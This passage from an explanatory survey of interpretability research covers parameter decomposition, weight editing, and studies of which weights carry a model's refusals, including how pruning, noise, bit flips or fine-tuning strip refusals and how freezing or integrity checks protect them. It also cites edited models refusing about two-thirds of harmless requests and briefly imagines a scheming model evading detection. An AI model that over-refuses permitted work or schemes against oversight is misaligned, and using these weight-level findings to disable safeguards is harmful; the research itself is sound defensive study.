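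The adversarial term handles components that can substitute for each other, which ablating one component at a time misses. Suppose ten subcomponents each add 1 to an output that is capped at 1, so any one of them is enough. A decomposition could wrongly label all ten as unimportant. If each then gets a random mask between 0 and 1, their total falls below 1 only about once in 3.6 million draws, so the stochastic term almost never detects the mistake. The adversarial term uses the most damaging masks, which switch off all ten and reduce the output to 0. To avoid that error, the importances must add up to at least 1. With p = 0.5, the penalty on importance is 1 if one subcomponent has full importance and 3.2 if all ten have an importance of 0.1, so training settles on one subcomponent.

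An adversary can also expose two pieces that cancel out by switching off only one, so VPD has to count both as important. In practice the search only approximates the worst case, because gradient ascent needs a nonzero gradient. In the example with ten backups, the output doesn't change until nearly all of them are off.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), an earlier version of the method, used gradients to estimate which components mattered. Each component was a full set of weights that took up as much memory as the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead used rank-1 components, learned their importances and applied random masks. Researchers tried both mainly on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers and found components of GPT-2 small that correspond to "golf" and "basketball". Neither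 version trained against ablations chosen to break the decomposition, and nobody had checked whether an SPD decomposition would survive them. VPD adds this test to training, along with the frequency penalty.

### What the adversary catches

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Researchers at Goodfire searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction. Six were enough, and with everything else switched off at once, the probability rose to 0.895. The six form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other favours pronouns after the verb "lost". Removing just one of these subcomponents from the intact model makes "his" the top prediction.

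However, these six subcomponents are far from a full explanation. With random masks on all the others, "her" still had a probability of 0.969, but four steps of gradient ascent found masks that cut it to less than 0.0005. The six raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. A search that used random masks kept 14 subcomponents and failed the same test. When the search included an adversary, it kept 150, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.443. Many published methods for finding the part of a network behind a behaviour don't check their results this way, and Goodfire's researchers argue that these methods' results are probably too simple as well.

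Removing a single subcomponent can have a large effect. When an angle bracket is open, the model predicts the closing one with probability 0.547. Removing one feed-forward subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In the last attention layer, removing all but one of the output subcomponents involved lowers it only to 0.498, while removing the remaining one eliminates the prediction. That subcomponent probably only sets the usual size of the activations. As with super weights, a large effect does not mean that a component holds specific knowledge.

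The 24 matrices gave 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. An average token needs 205 of them. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Braun and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a feed-forward block with a wider network that uses few of its units at a time. VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active pieces, but this clear advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

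Adversarial search can still break the decomposition by finding combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal severely changes the output. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit accidental interference between pieces that play no real part in a prediction. They suggest aiming for a decomposition that withstands the ablations people are likely to perform.

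### Every emoticon becomes a surprised face

The researchers chose to edit how the model completes emoticons such as :) and ;(. They wanted it to predict "o" after the eyes, which produces the surprised face :o. The edit had to act only where the model was about to complete an emoticon, since colons also appear in lists and ordinary sentences.

Braun and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's down projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. They picked one with the automatically generated label "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". They kept its read direction V and replaced its write direction U with

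−α uₒ / ‖uₒ‖

Here uₒ is the direction that the model's output matrix uses to score the token "o", ‖uₒ‖ is its length, and α is the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because the dot product of V with the input is negative at emoticons. If the dot product is −2 and α is 3, the subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of uₒ.

The edit is a rank-1 change to a 768-by-3,072 matrix, which has about 2.4 million weights. It takes no training, although the decomposition had to be trained first. The new direction comes from the model's own output matrix, so the researchers had to choose only the subcomponent and α.

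They measured success as the average probability of "o" after tokens on which the subcomponent is active. They measured side effects in two ways:

- Surrounding divergence is the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after an emoticon's first character.
- Global divergence is the KL divergence on all tokens, from the whole dataset, for which the subcomponent is unimportant.

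The paper plots the probability of "o" against each kind of divergence for a range of strengths, rather than giving a single success rate, and compares the curves with those of LoRA adapters on the same matrix. The researchers trained the adapters to predict "o" at the same tokens, with a penalty for changing the predictions around them. Adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on surrounding divergence but worse on global divergence, while those trained on 947 examples did better on both.

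The measures of success and side effects both depend on where the subcomponent is active. Predicting "o" after the colon in "Note:" would count as a success if the subcomponent also responded there, and any emoticons it missed would not count as failures. The results therefore do not show that the edited model turns every emoticon into a surprised face, and the other five emoticon subcomponents may still make the usual endings more likely.

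Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit demonstrates that VPD finds "real computational machinery". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one successful edit, because editing a fact can work well even in a place where the model does not store it. The only baselines were LoRA adapters. A more informative control would be to find the read direction more simply, for example by subtracting the average activation at ordinary colons from the average at emoticons, and pair it with the same new write direction. If that worked equally well, the decomposition would have contributed little to the edit.

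The researchers call the result very preliminary. They tried only this one editing technique, and another layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, which may cause some of the side effects. They also acknowledge that they cherry-picked the behaviour because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with it. They think such edits are most promising where labelled training data is hard to get or where people want to understand what an edit does.

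### Fine-tuning a single number

In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher used the same model and decomposition to remove a much broader ability, predicting German text, while preserving the model's ability to predict English. Training adjusted only the strengths of chosen subcomponents, so it could amplify, weaken or reverse them but not create new ones.

The first attempt used the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. It damaged French, Spanish and Italian too because, according to their labels, most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general. The researcher then trained the strength of the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The best solution reversed its sign. With about four German tokens as training data, German predictions fell to random guessing while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices, with about 55,000 trainable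 numbers at rank 1, needed 32 German tokens to match this result.

The methods differed more in their side effects. By mistake, the training penalised damage only to English. The LoRA adapters usually harmed French and Spanish, whereas reversing the German subcomponent, a single-number edit, barely affected them. A LoRA adapter on only the matrix that contains this subcomponent still harmed them, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to prevent this. The single-number edit did damage Italian, and closer inspection showed that the subcomponent also responds to some Italian, which its label did not reflect.

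The researcher acknowledges that the comparison favours the decomposition, because finding and labelling the subcomponents had already used plenty of German text beyond the four tokens counted. It is also unclear whether other ways of splitting up a model would have allowed an edit with equally few side effects. Still, this edit is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit that VPD's subcomponents can limit side effects, because the model retained languages that the training was not set up to protect.

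### Larger models

All these results come from one very small model. When Braun and colleagues announced VPD, they described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They are more cautious in their paper, which lists better adversarial searches and better importance networks among the improvements that scaling may need.

Two other groups have since tested VPD on matrices from larger models, with poor results. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To test whether the components were understandable, they showed a judge model four texts that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 20% of the time for VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for components from ASPD,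 the group's own method. VPD's components also overlapped far more than ASPD's in the tokens that activated them.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. VPD trains each piece partly on its effect on the model's final output, so in a deep model the signal must pass through many later layers. ASPD instead trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, and ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. Adding a similar local target to VPD improved it, but not to ASPD's level.

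Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. With its original objective, VPD did not reproduce the models' predictions closely enough to be included in their main comparison, though a version with a local target did. Their alternative approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. It needs less than 1% of the data, and they applied it to one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

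Both groups were promoting their own methods. They also replaced one matrix at a time in these comparisons, whereas Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole model. The alternatives also lack VPD's distinctive features. ASPD leaves out the ablation terms, which had mixed or negative effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. Yan, Huang and colleagues check a set of pieces by replacing all the others with their average values at once. As the princess example shows, a set can pass that kind of test and still miss most of what the prediction depends on.

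### Whether sparse explanations exist

A deeper objection is that VPD assumes sparsity, meaning that most of the model's machinery is irrelevant on any one token. In the discussion under Braun and colleagues' announcement, one commenter doubted that this holds for the mechanisms that matter most. If a model were scheming to avoid detection, the machinery behind the scheming might be active on a large share of tokens. The commenter added that transformers do not look very sparse in general, but said sparse explanations might still exist because the world the models describe can probably be explained in sparse terms.

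One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find pieces that are active almost everywhere. In the small model, a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to the previous token is important on nearly every token. The method has difficulty when several mechanisms in the same layer are all active on every token, because nothing then distinguishes them. If two mechanisms are each active on a large share of tokens but not always together, separating them should lower the training loss, though the developer did not know whether current training could do this in practice.

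Later evidence for sparsity came from individual neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. According to a summary of the results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues from such findings that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a decomposition. If so, VPD may not be necessary for finding sparse explanations.

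The 2.9% figure comes from removing the weakest activations together. This is one of very many possible combinations, and an adversary would choose a different one. Even when activity is sparse, a small edit may not be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact.

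## The parameters on which refusals depend, and attempts to protect them

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. If refusals depend on a small share of a model's weights, damaging those weights could disable refusals while leaving the model otherwise capable. A small share of weights might also be easier to protect.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. Without them, the models complied with most harmful requests but kept much of their accuracy on standard tests. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals, regardless of their role in ordinary tasks, also ruined the models' general abilities, probably because recognising a harmful request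 requires understanding it.

Further training often weakens refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. One defence is to freeze the important weights, leaving them unchanged while the rest of the model trains. Wei and colleagues found that this protected refusals only against slight retraining. When they froze the two-thirds of weights most important to refusals, attacks succeeded 23% of the time after a little retraining, compared with 53% without freezing. After ten times as much retraining, the rates were 89% and 94%, and freezing about half of the weights made no difference. They suggest that training can build new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

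### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, proposed a new score for finding these weights, Expected Safety Impact (ESI). A second model, the judge, reads each response to a harmful request and gives the probability that the response is safe. The expected safety, S, is the average of these probabilities. The score of a weight θ is

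ESI(θ) = |σ(θ) × ∂S/∂θ|

Here ∂S/∂θ is the gradient of expected safety, and σ(θ) is a standard deviation, which measures spread.

The gradient is hard to compute because a model writes by choosing one token at a time. A tiny change to a weight either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it, so the judge's verdict does not change smoothly. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They add random noise to the logits, divide by a small number called the temperature, and apply softmax. The result might be 98% "Sorry" and 2% everything else, which is close to a real choice but varies smoothly with the weights. Since the judge may have a different vocabulary, a table of ones and zeros matches the tokens the two models share. Backpropagation can then run from the judge's verdict through the blended text to every weight in the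 first model.

The spread, σ, estimates how far a weight is likely to move. SNIP instead uses the weight's own size, which is right for predicting the effect of removing the weight. But fine-tuning moves weights without removing them, and it can move a weight near zero as far as a large one.

Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 0.1. The first has a value of 0.001 and a spread of 0.02, and the second has a value of 0.05 and a spread of 0.01. Multiplying size by gradient gives 0.0001 and 0.005, so the second looks 50 times as important. ESI gives 0.002 and 0.001, so the first ranks higher.

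A single weight in a finished model has one value, so it has no spread of its own. The spread σ is presumably calculated over the matrix or layer that contains the weight, since Qi and colleagues justify it by differences between modules and layers. If so, σ is the same for every weight in that matrix or layer, and ESI ranks those weights by gradient alone. σ then affects only comparisons between weights from different matrices or layers.

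### Testing the score

To check the ranking, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights and measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that they had not used to compute the scores. The table compares ESI with random weights and with the most damaging of four other selection methods, which included SNIP and Wanda.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Best rival's 1% | ESI's 1% |
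|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (mixture of experts) | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

A response counted as a successful attack only if it carried out the harmful request in full, so gibberish from a broken model would not have raised these figures. Scoring the responses with a different judge changed the results by at most 2.7 percentage points.

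The comparison favours ESI in one respect, because ESI assumes that weights are changed by noise, whereas SNIP and Wanda predict the effect of removing a weight. The random weights also came from the whole model, not just the matrices ESI picked out, so part of ESI's advantage may come from choosing the right matrices rather than the right weights within them.

The reasoning behind the score is less well supported than the ranking. Random noise raised attack success in all eight models tested. If the effect of a weight were linear, as the formula assumes, the noise would have been as likely to make a model safer as to make it less safe. The noise must therefore do much of its damage through curvature and interactions between weights, which the formula leaves out.

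In dense models, which have no separate experts, the highest scores are mainly in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information a head carries from one token to another. In mixture-of-experts models, the highest scores are mainly in late-layer experts. A protection designed for one type of model may therefore cover the wrong weights in the other. Wei and colleagues found that in Llama-2, a dense model, the weights important for refusals and for ordinary tasks overlapped more in attention than in feed-forward blocks. If this also holds for newer models, many of the weights that ESI selects in dense models will be hard to separate from those needed for ordinary tasks.

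### Whether there is a stable set of weights

A protected set of components is more useful if it does not depend on which harmful requests researchers used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four earlier methods, not including ESI, find such sets. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once, so a method that always selected the same components would score 1.

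SNIP scored 0.28–0.46, depending on the model and the share of weights selected, and Wanda scored 0.55–0.72. A method that selects whole neurons scored 0.48–0.62, and one based on LoRA weights scored as low as 0.01. The researchers could not reproduce the published results of a method that selects layers. Scores fell when the researchers excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, to 0.14–0.19 for the whole-neuron method.

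Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region, but their measure can give a low score even when the selections mostly agree. If each of ten selections contained 100 weights, with 60 common to all ten and 40 found in no other selection, the score would be 60 / (60 + 400), or 0.13. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the observed overlap is far above chance. Some of that overlap is unrelated to safety, though, because SNIP and Wanda both rank weights partly by their size, which is the same for every set of requests.

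When each set of requests covered a single subject, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda also selected more similar weights for subjects with more similar wording (correlations of 0.51–0.77). Protecting the weights found with one kind of request may therefore not protect refusals of other kinds of request.

### Sparing the sensitive weights during fine-tuning

To limit accidental damage, Qi and colleagues use ESI in a method called Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), which trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. They fine-tuned three models for 1,000 steps on mathematics, news classification or medical questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests.

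| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% (SPA) | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

Both sets of trained weights are the same size and give equally good task performance, so the difference in safety comes from which weights were trained. The paper's abstract reports a loss of safety within 1%. That is nearly right for HarmBench, where attack success rose by 0.1–1.1 points across the three models and three tasks, but on WildJailbreak it rose by 1.7–2.0 points.

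This seems to contradict the 2024 result, in which freezing hardly helped. Wei and colleagues also used harmless examples for retraining, so the results don't seem to differ because one study tested accidental damage and the other a deliberate attack.

Wei and colleagues also left at least a third of the weights free to change, compared with a tenth in SPA, and used older models and a different score. The difference in training data may matter more. They retrained on examples of following general instructions, which may teach a model to comply with whatever it is asked. The SPA tests used mathematics problems and news articles, which have little to do with compliance. Without protection, attack success rose to 94% in Wei and colleagues' experiment, while training a random 10% of weights in the SPA tests raised it by only 9–11 points on HarmBench. SPA has thus prevented a modest loss of safety,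 but nobody has shown that it would prevent a near-total one.

Whoever runs the training decides whether to freeze weights, so an attacker with a copy of the model can simply leave them unfrozen. Freezing can help a developer who wants to keep a model's refusals, or a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and controls which weights change. Even then, a customer could supply harmful examples, which SPA's tests did not include. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the 10% of weights left unfrozen amounts to 800 million. Since training 13 numbers can noticeably improve a model's mathematics, training 800 million weights is probably more than enough to teach it to comply with harmful requests.

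### Freezing directions instead of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that individual weights are the wrong things to freeze. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on w₁ + w₂, with both weights equal to 1. If w₁ is frozen, training can still halve the sum by reducing w₂ to 0. The two weights can also be described by their sum, 2, and their difference, 0. If training may change only the difference, it can move the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, for example, but the sum stays at 2.

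Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole matrices. It records the inputs that reach a matrix when the model refuses harmful requests and finds the main directions along which those inputs vary. It then rewrites the matrix in terms of these directions, uses gradients to find the entries that matter most for refusals, and freezes the top 10%.

In a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 53.8% with nothing frozen. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered it to 34.0%, freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%, and freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7%. Freezing individual weights therefore helped considerably in a model from the same family that Wei and colleagues studied. This is further evidence that the outcome depends on the training data and the test.

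The advantage of the new coordinates was smaller in the chat version of the model. After training on mathematics, attack success was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Freezing in the original coordinates achieved 11.6 points of WSR-Tune's 13.9-point reduction, and it lowered accuracy in mathematics by 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 for WSR-Tune.

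Freezing the wrong parameters may be worse than freezing nothing. SN-Tune, which Kim and colleagues describe as freezing neurons important for safety, led to higher attack success than ordinary fine-tuning in all six models in their main comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. They chose the learning rate separately for each method, which may explain part of this gap.

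Long training could be a problem for all these methods. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how harmless training can damage safety even if its first steps avoid every direction on which safety depends, because the curvature of the training loss can bend the path towards those directions. Under the paper's conditions, the distance moved along sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. At that minimum rate, doubling the training time makes the distance 4 times as large and the damage 16 times as large.

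The theorem applies only early in training, near the starting point, and only if curvature links the new task to the sensitive directions. Freezing a weight stops it from drifting, but a sensitive direction may also involve weights that are not frozen. SPA's good results after 1,000 steps are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after 10,000.

### Checking stored weights for corruption

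Freezing weights stops training from changing them, but it does not protect them from faulty memory or an attacker who alters the stored numbers. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) found in simulations that a still smaller share of weights, under 0.2%, strongly affected refusals in one Llama-2 chat model. They proposed integrity checks for such weights.

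The reason to check only selected weights is to save memory. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let a computer detect and repair errors. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, estimates that one extra byte for every eight would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a 7-billion-parameter model with one byte per weight. At the same rate, protecting the 3.1–5.3% of weights that the study identified as sensitive would add 27–46 megabytes. In the design it tested, this protection increased the number of changes an attacker needed, even when the attacker searched again among the unprotected weights.

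Newer techniques reduce the overhead of protecting every weight. *SANAI* (2026) describes an error-correcting code that stores its extra bits inside the weights, so it needs no additional memory. With random errors injected at a rate of 8%, Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 8.32 with the code and about a million without it. The code can repair only a few errors in each block of weights, so the method uses a secret key to scatter each block across the model. In a test on a small image classifier, an attack caused 500 errors and the code could repair four per block. When blocks consisted of neighbouring weights, 22 blocks had too many errors to repair. When the blocks were scattered, no block had more than three errors.

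Detection can also run while the model is in use. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports catching up to 99% of single-bit errors, and nearly all cases with more than two bit errors, while adding about 1–7.7% to running time. If protecting the whole model adds so little running time, it is safer than relying on a list of sensitive weights, because the list may be incomplete and an error elsewhere, for example in a super weight, can ruin the model in other ways.

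### Strengthening refusals with few weights

Qi and colleagues also use ESI to add refusals to models that have had no safety training. Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) trains only the top-scoring 1% of weights for 100 steps, on harmful requests paired with refusals. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, attack success on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%, a LoRA adapter lowered it to 18.4%, and training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. (For what appears to be the same SET run, the paper's text gives 9.1% instead of 5.2%.)

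The paper claims that SET cuts attack success by over 50%. In relative terms, this is true for all three models, both training sets and both tests, where the reductions are 66% or more, but several of the reductions are smaller than 50 percentage points.

SET also left scores in mathematics, general knowledge and programming almost unchanged, whereas training every weight lowered them. But the paper reports these scores for instruction-tuned models and the safety gains for base models. The tests also do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and training on refusals alone could make such refusals more frequent.

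Removing weights may also help protect refusals. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights least important for refusals slightly improved resistance to some attacks, perhaps because a few of those weights made refusals less likely.

### Carrying refusals into other languages

Models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language that was rare in their training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for feed-forward neurons whose activations differ sharply between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the neurons they found for English reduced harmful responses in several other languages, but by varying amounts. The neurons found for rarer languages overlapped less with the English set, so amplifying the English neurons may miss many of the neurons that matter in those languages.

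Liang and colleagues therefore edit the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful request in another language produces activations closer to those it would produce in English. Like Steer2Edit, the method calculates its edit without further training. It finds the change ΔW that minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖ZΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

- X holds the inputs to these weights for harmful requests in the other language.
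- D is the gap between the neurons' values for those requests and the values wanted, which come from English.
- Z holds the inputs for harmless requests, so the second term penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.
- γ and λ set the strength of the two penalties, and the last term keeps the edit small.

Suppose there is only one weight, λ is 0, a harmful request gives the weight an input of 1, and the gap is 2. If harmless requests give it an input of 0, ΔW = 2 closes the whole gap. If they give it an input of 0.5 and γ is 4, the best compromise is ΔW = 1, which closes half the gap. The method also limits the rank of the edit. Ranks from 4 to 512 gave similar results in the smallest Llama model, so a very low rank is enough.

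The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received an unsafe response before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

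Unsafe responses from these four models fell by 46–81% in Japanese but only by 20–41% in Bengali, where the models were least safe to begin with. In Hebrew, the edit made both Llama models slightly worse. These results appear to contradict Liang and colleagues' description of the gains as particularly large for rarer languages. A translation model produced the requests and another model judged the responses, so errors in either could affect the results for rarer languages.

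The side effects were mostly small. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on multilingual mathematics fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, although Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on a test of general knowledge. But the edit depends heavily on its reference examples. With only one of the two kinds of reference data, Llama-3.2-1B's mathematics accuracy fell to almost zero and the attack success rate rose from 28% to 69%.

MPO, an existing method that trains the model on several languages, did better than the edit in all five Qwen models and worse in both Llama models. Combining MPO with the edit gave the lowest average number of unsafe responses in all seven models.

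It is less clear that the chosen neurons are special. When Liang and colleagues instead used neurons selected by another group's method in Llama-3.2-1B, attack success fell to 14.9%, compared with 17.5% for their own selection. They did not include randomly chosen neurons in this comparison. Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness showed that a successful edit does not establish that a behaviour depends on the components it changed.

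## Strengthening a wanted behaviour through selected heads and neurons

Most of the methods in the previous section protect a behaviour that a model already has. Researchers also edit selected components to strengthen a behaviour, for instance to make a model more truthful or better at mathematics. They often credit the choice of components for an edit's success and limited side effects. Supporting that claim requires evidence that editing other components would have done worse, because a strong enough edit may work almost anywhere in a model.

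### From a steering vector to weight edits

Steer2Edit, which Sun and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a steering vector to decide which components to edit. The researchers compute a separate vector v for each layer's attention block and feed-forward block. Each v is the difference between the block's average outputs with and without a trait. They then look for heads and neurons whose outputs already point along v or against it, and change how strongly those outputs do so.

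Each component has a weight matrix W that turns its input h into an output Wh, which it adds to the residual stream. W is the matrix that writes the result for a head, or the neuron's weights in the down projection for a neuron. Steer2Edit adds a rank-1 update λukᵀ to W, so it has to find an output direction u, an input direction k and a strength λ.

The edit should change the component's output only along v. Along any direction z perpendicular to v, it changes the output by λ(z · u)(k · h), which is zero for every input only if z · u = 0. This must hold for every such z, so u has to point along v, and Sun and colleagues set u = v/‖v‖.

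The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the edit. For an input h, the component's alignment with v is vᵀWh, which equals (Wᵀv) · h, and the edit changes this alignment by an amount proportional to k · h. The researchers want the change to be largest on inputs where the component already writes most strongly along v, so they choose the k that maximises the correlation between k · h and (Wᵀv) · h. This is k = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖, which makes the two exactly proportional.

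Suppose v = (1, 0) and W has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). Then Wᵀv = (3, 4), which has length 5, so k = (0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 1), the original output is (7, 3). An edit of strength λ = 1 adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along v and makes the output (8.4, 3). The first number grows by a fifth and the second stays the same. This holds for any input because, when v has length 1, the edit strengthens or weakens what the component already writes along v, multiplying it by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖.

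To set the strengths, Steer2Edit gives each component a score g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's output for its average input. The score is 1 if that output points along v, −1 if it points the opposite way and 0 if it is at right angles to v. The method then chooses all the strengths to maximise

Σ gλ − ρ(α Σ|λ| + ½(1 − α) Σλ²)

The first sum rewards edits that agree with the scores. The second penalises every unit of edit strength equally, so components with weak scores get no edit, and the third discourages very large edits. ρ sets the overall penalty strength, with separate values for heads and neurons, and α divides it between the two penalties.

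Each strength appears in its own terms, so the method can solve for one component at a time. For a positive λ, the derivative is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ, which is zero at λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)). If g is between 0 and ρα, this formula gives a negative number, and the best choice is λ = 0. Negative scores work the same way with the sign reversed, which gives

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

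This rule is called soft thresholding. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the threshold ρα is 0.3 and the denominator is 0.2:

| Score g | Calculation | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −(0.4 − 0.3) / 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | below the threshold | 0 |

The component with a score of −0.4 usually writes against v, and its negative strength weakens that contribution. If v has length 1 and ‖Wᵀv‖ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, and the component stops writing along v. If ‖Wᵀv‖ is below 0.5, the multiplier is negative, and the component's contribution along v changes sign.

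### Gains over steering and their cost

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three methods that add a steering vector while the model runs. One adds a vector at every layer, another at a single layer, and the third adjusts the steering as it goes. The table shows Steer2Edit's average gain over the best of the three when the models performed equally well on unrelated tasks.

| Behaviour | Models | Gain |
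|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests under attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.2% |
| Preferring true answers | Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.8% |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 12.2% |

Matched performance here means that the edited model does as well as the steered one, and both may do worse than the original. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit raised refusals under attack from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy in mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering that model raised refusals to only 79.4% for a similar loss of accuracy. The loss varies greatly between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also handles images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

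A model can score well on refusals by refusing almost everything, so the researchers also tested about 1,000 harmless requests that look suspicious. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused 60.1% of these, and the edit raised this to 66.4%. With steering that produced a similar rate of mistaken refusals (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the time under attack. So the edit distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than steering does, though the edited model still refuses about two-thirds of these harmless ones.

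The truthfulness score is the share of questions on which a model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 40.3% to 53.1%, and a second test showed a similar gain. Average accuracy on other tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. An AI judge had labelled the responses that define the steering vector v as true or false. When the researchers repeated the process with a different judge, which agreed with the first on 84% of responses, truthfulness reached 50.6% and accuracy on other tasks was 66.3%. Some of the side effects therefore depend on the examples that define v.

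The edit shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning on MATH-500 from 6,675 tokens to 4,136. The edited model scored 44.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 67.5% for a model given a variant of the edit that left its MATH-500 reasoning nearly at the original length. The loss looks smaller when averaged over four tests than it is on the hardest questions, where long reasoning probably helps most.

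### A few heads or many neurons

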